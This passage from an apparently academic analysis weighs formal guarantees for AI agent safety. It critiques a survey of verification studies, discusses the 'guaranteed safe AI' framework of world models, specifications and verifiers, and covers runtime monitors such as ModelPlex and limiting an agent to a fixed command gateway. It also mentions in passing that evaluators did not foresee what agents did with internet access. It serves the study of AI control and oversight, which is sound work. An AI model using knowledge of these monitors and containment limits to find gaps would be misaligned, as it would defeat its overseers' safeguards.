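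The ratings are, if anything, generous. Dantas and colleagues start every claim at "high", while GRADE starts observational studies at "low". Both moderate ratings would drop if they started at "low".

Only two of the 38 studies verify systems of several agents. One checks how a plan divides tasks among robots by combining everything into a single automaton. The other treats the language model as an unpredictable part of one finite-state machine. Neither uses ATL, so neither can express that a particular agent or group could have prevented a harm. The survey also mentions a newer model checker for ATL*, an extension of ATL, which is not among the 38.

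The survey may have missed relevant work, because one person did the original screening. When three of the authors repeated the search in September, they found 11 suitable papers that weren't in the survey, 10 of which were already available in May. One of the survey's tables also lists ATL as undecidable under imperfect information, but that result holds only for agents with perfect recall.

### Whether adequate models are possible

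*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for model-based guarantees. It defines a system as "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must hold, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

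A proof is appealing because it covers every case in the model, while tests cover only the cases somebody tried. The world model needs to include only the effects that matter for the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating those effects where feasible.

The main objection is that nobody can build such a model for a capable agent in an open environment. The relevant effects are hard to list in advance. AISI's staff, for example, didn't foresee what their agents would do with internet access. If the designer assumes that people on the internet might do anything, the model is safe but almost nothing can be proved in it. Even Mitsch and Platzer, whose method depends on models, concede that no model of a physical system will ever be perfect.

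A designer could respond by using several world models and stating how likely each is to be right, which the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows. This states the doubt about the models but doesn't remove it. Suppose a designer is 95% sure of a model and proves that the chance of harm in it is at most 0.1%. If the model is wrong, the proof doesn't limit the chance of harm, so the overall limit is about 5.1% (0.95 × 0.1% + 5%). Almost all of that comes from doubt about the model, which a better proof wouldn't reduce.

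ModelPlex offers a more practical answer: detect when the system's behavior no longer fits the model, then fall back on a safe action. This works if such an action exists. Paying nothing prevents wrong payments, but it is itself a harm when a genuine payment is due.

The most convincing reply to the objection is to shrink the part of the world that needs a model. If D can affect the bank account only through a gateway with a fixed list of commands, the designer needs to model those commands and the account, but not D's network. If D can also send emails, the objection applies again, because the model then has to cover what the recipients might do.

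In a responsibility check, the advice to overestimate what an agent can do applies only to agents outside the coalition, because the proof model uses lower bounds for the coalition's members. An enforced list of commands limits what D can do, but it can't make a language model reject a fake invoice. The objection about learned agents is therefore strongest where the proof depends on a learned agent to prevent the harm. A designer can often avoid this dependence by giving the job to a simple program, such as one that rejects every invoice without a matching order.
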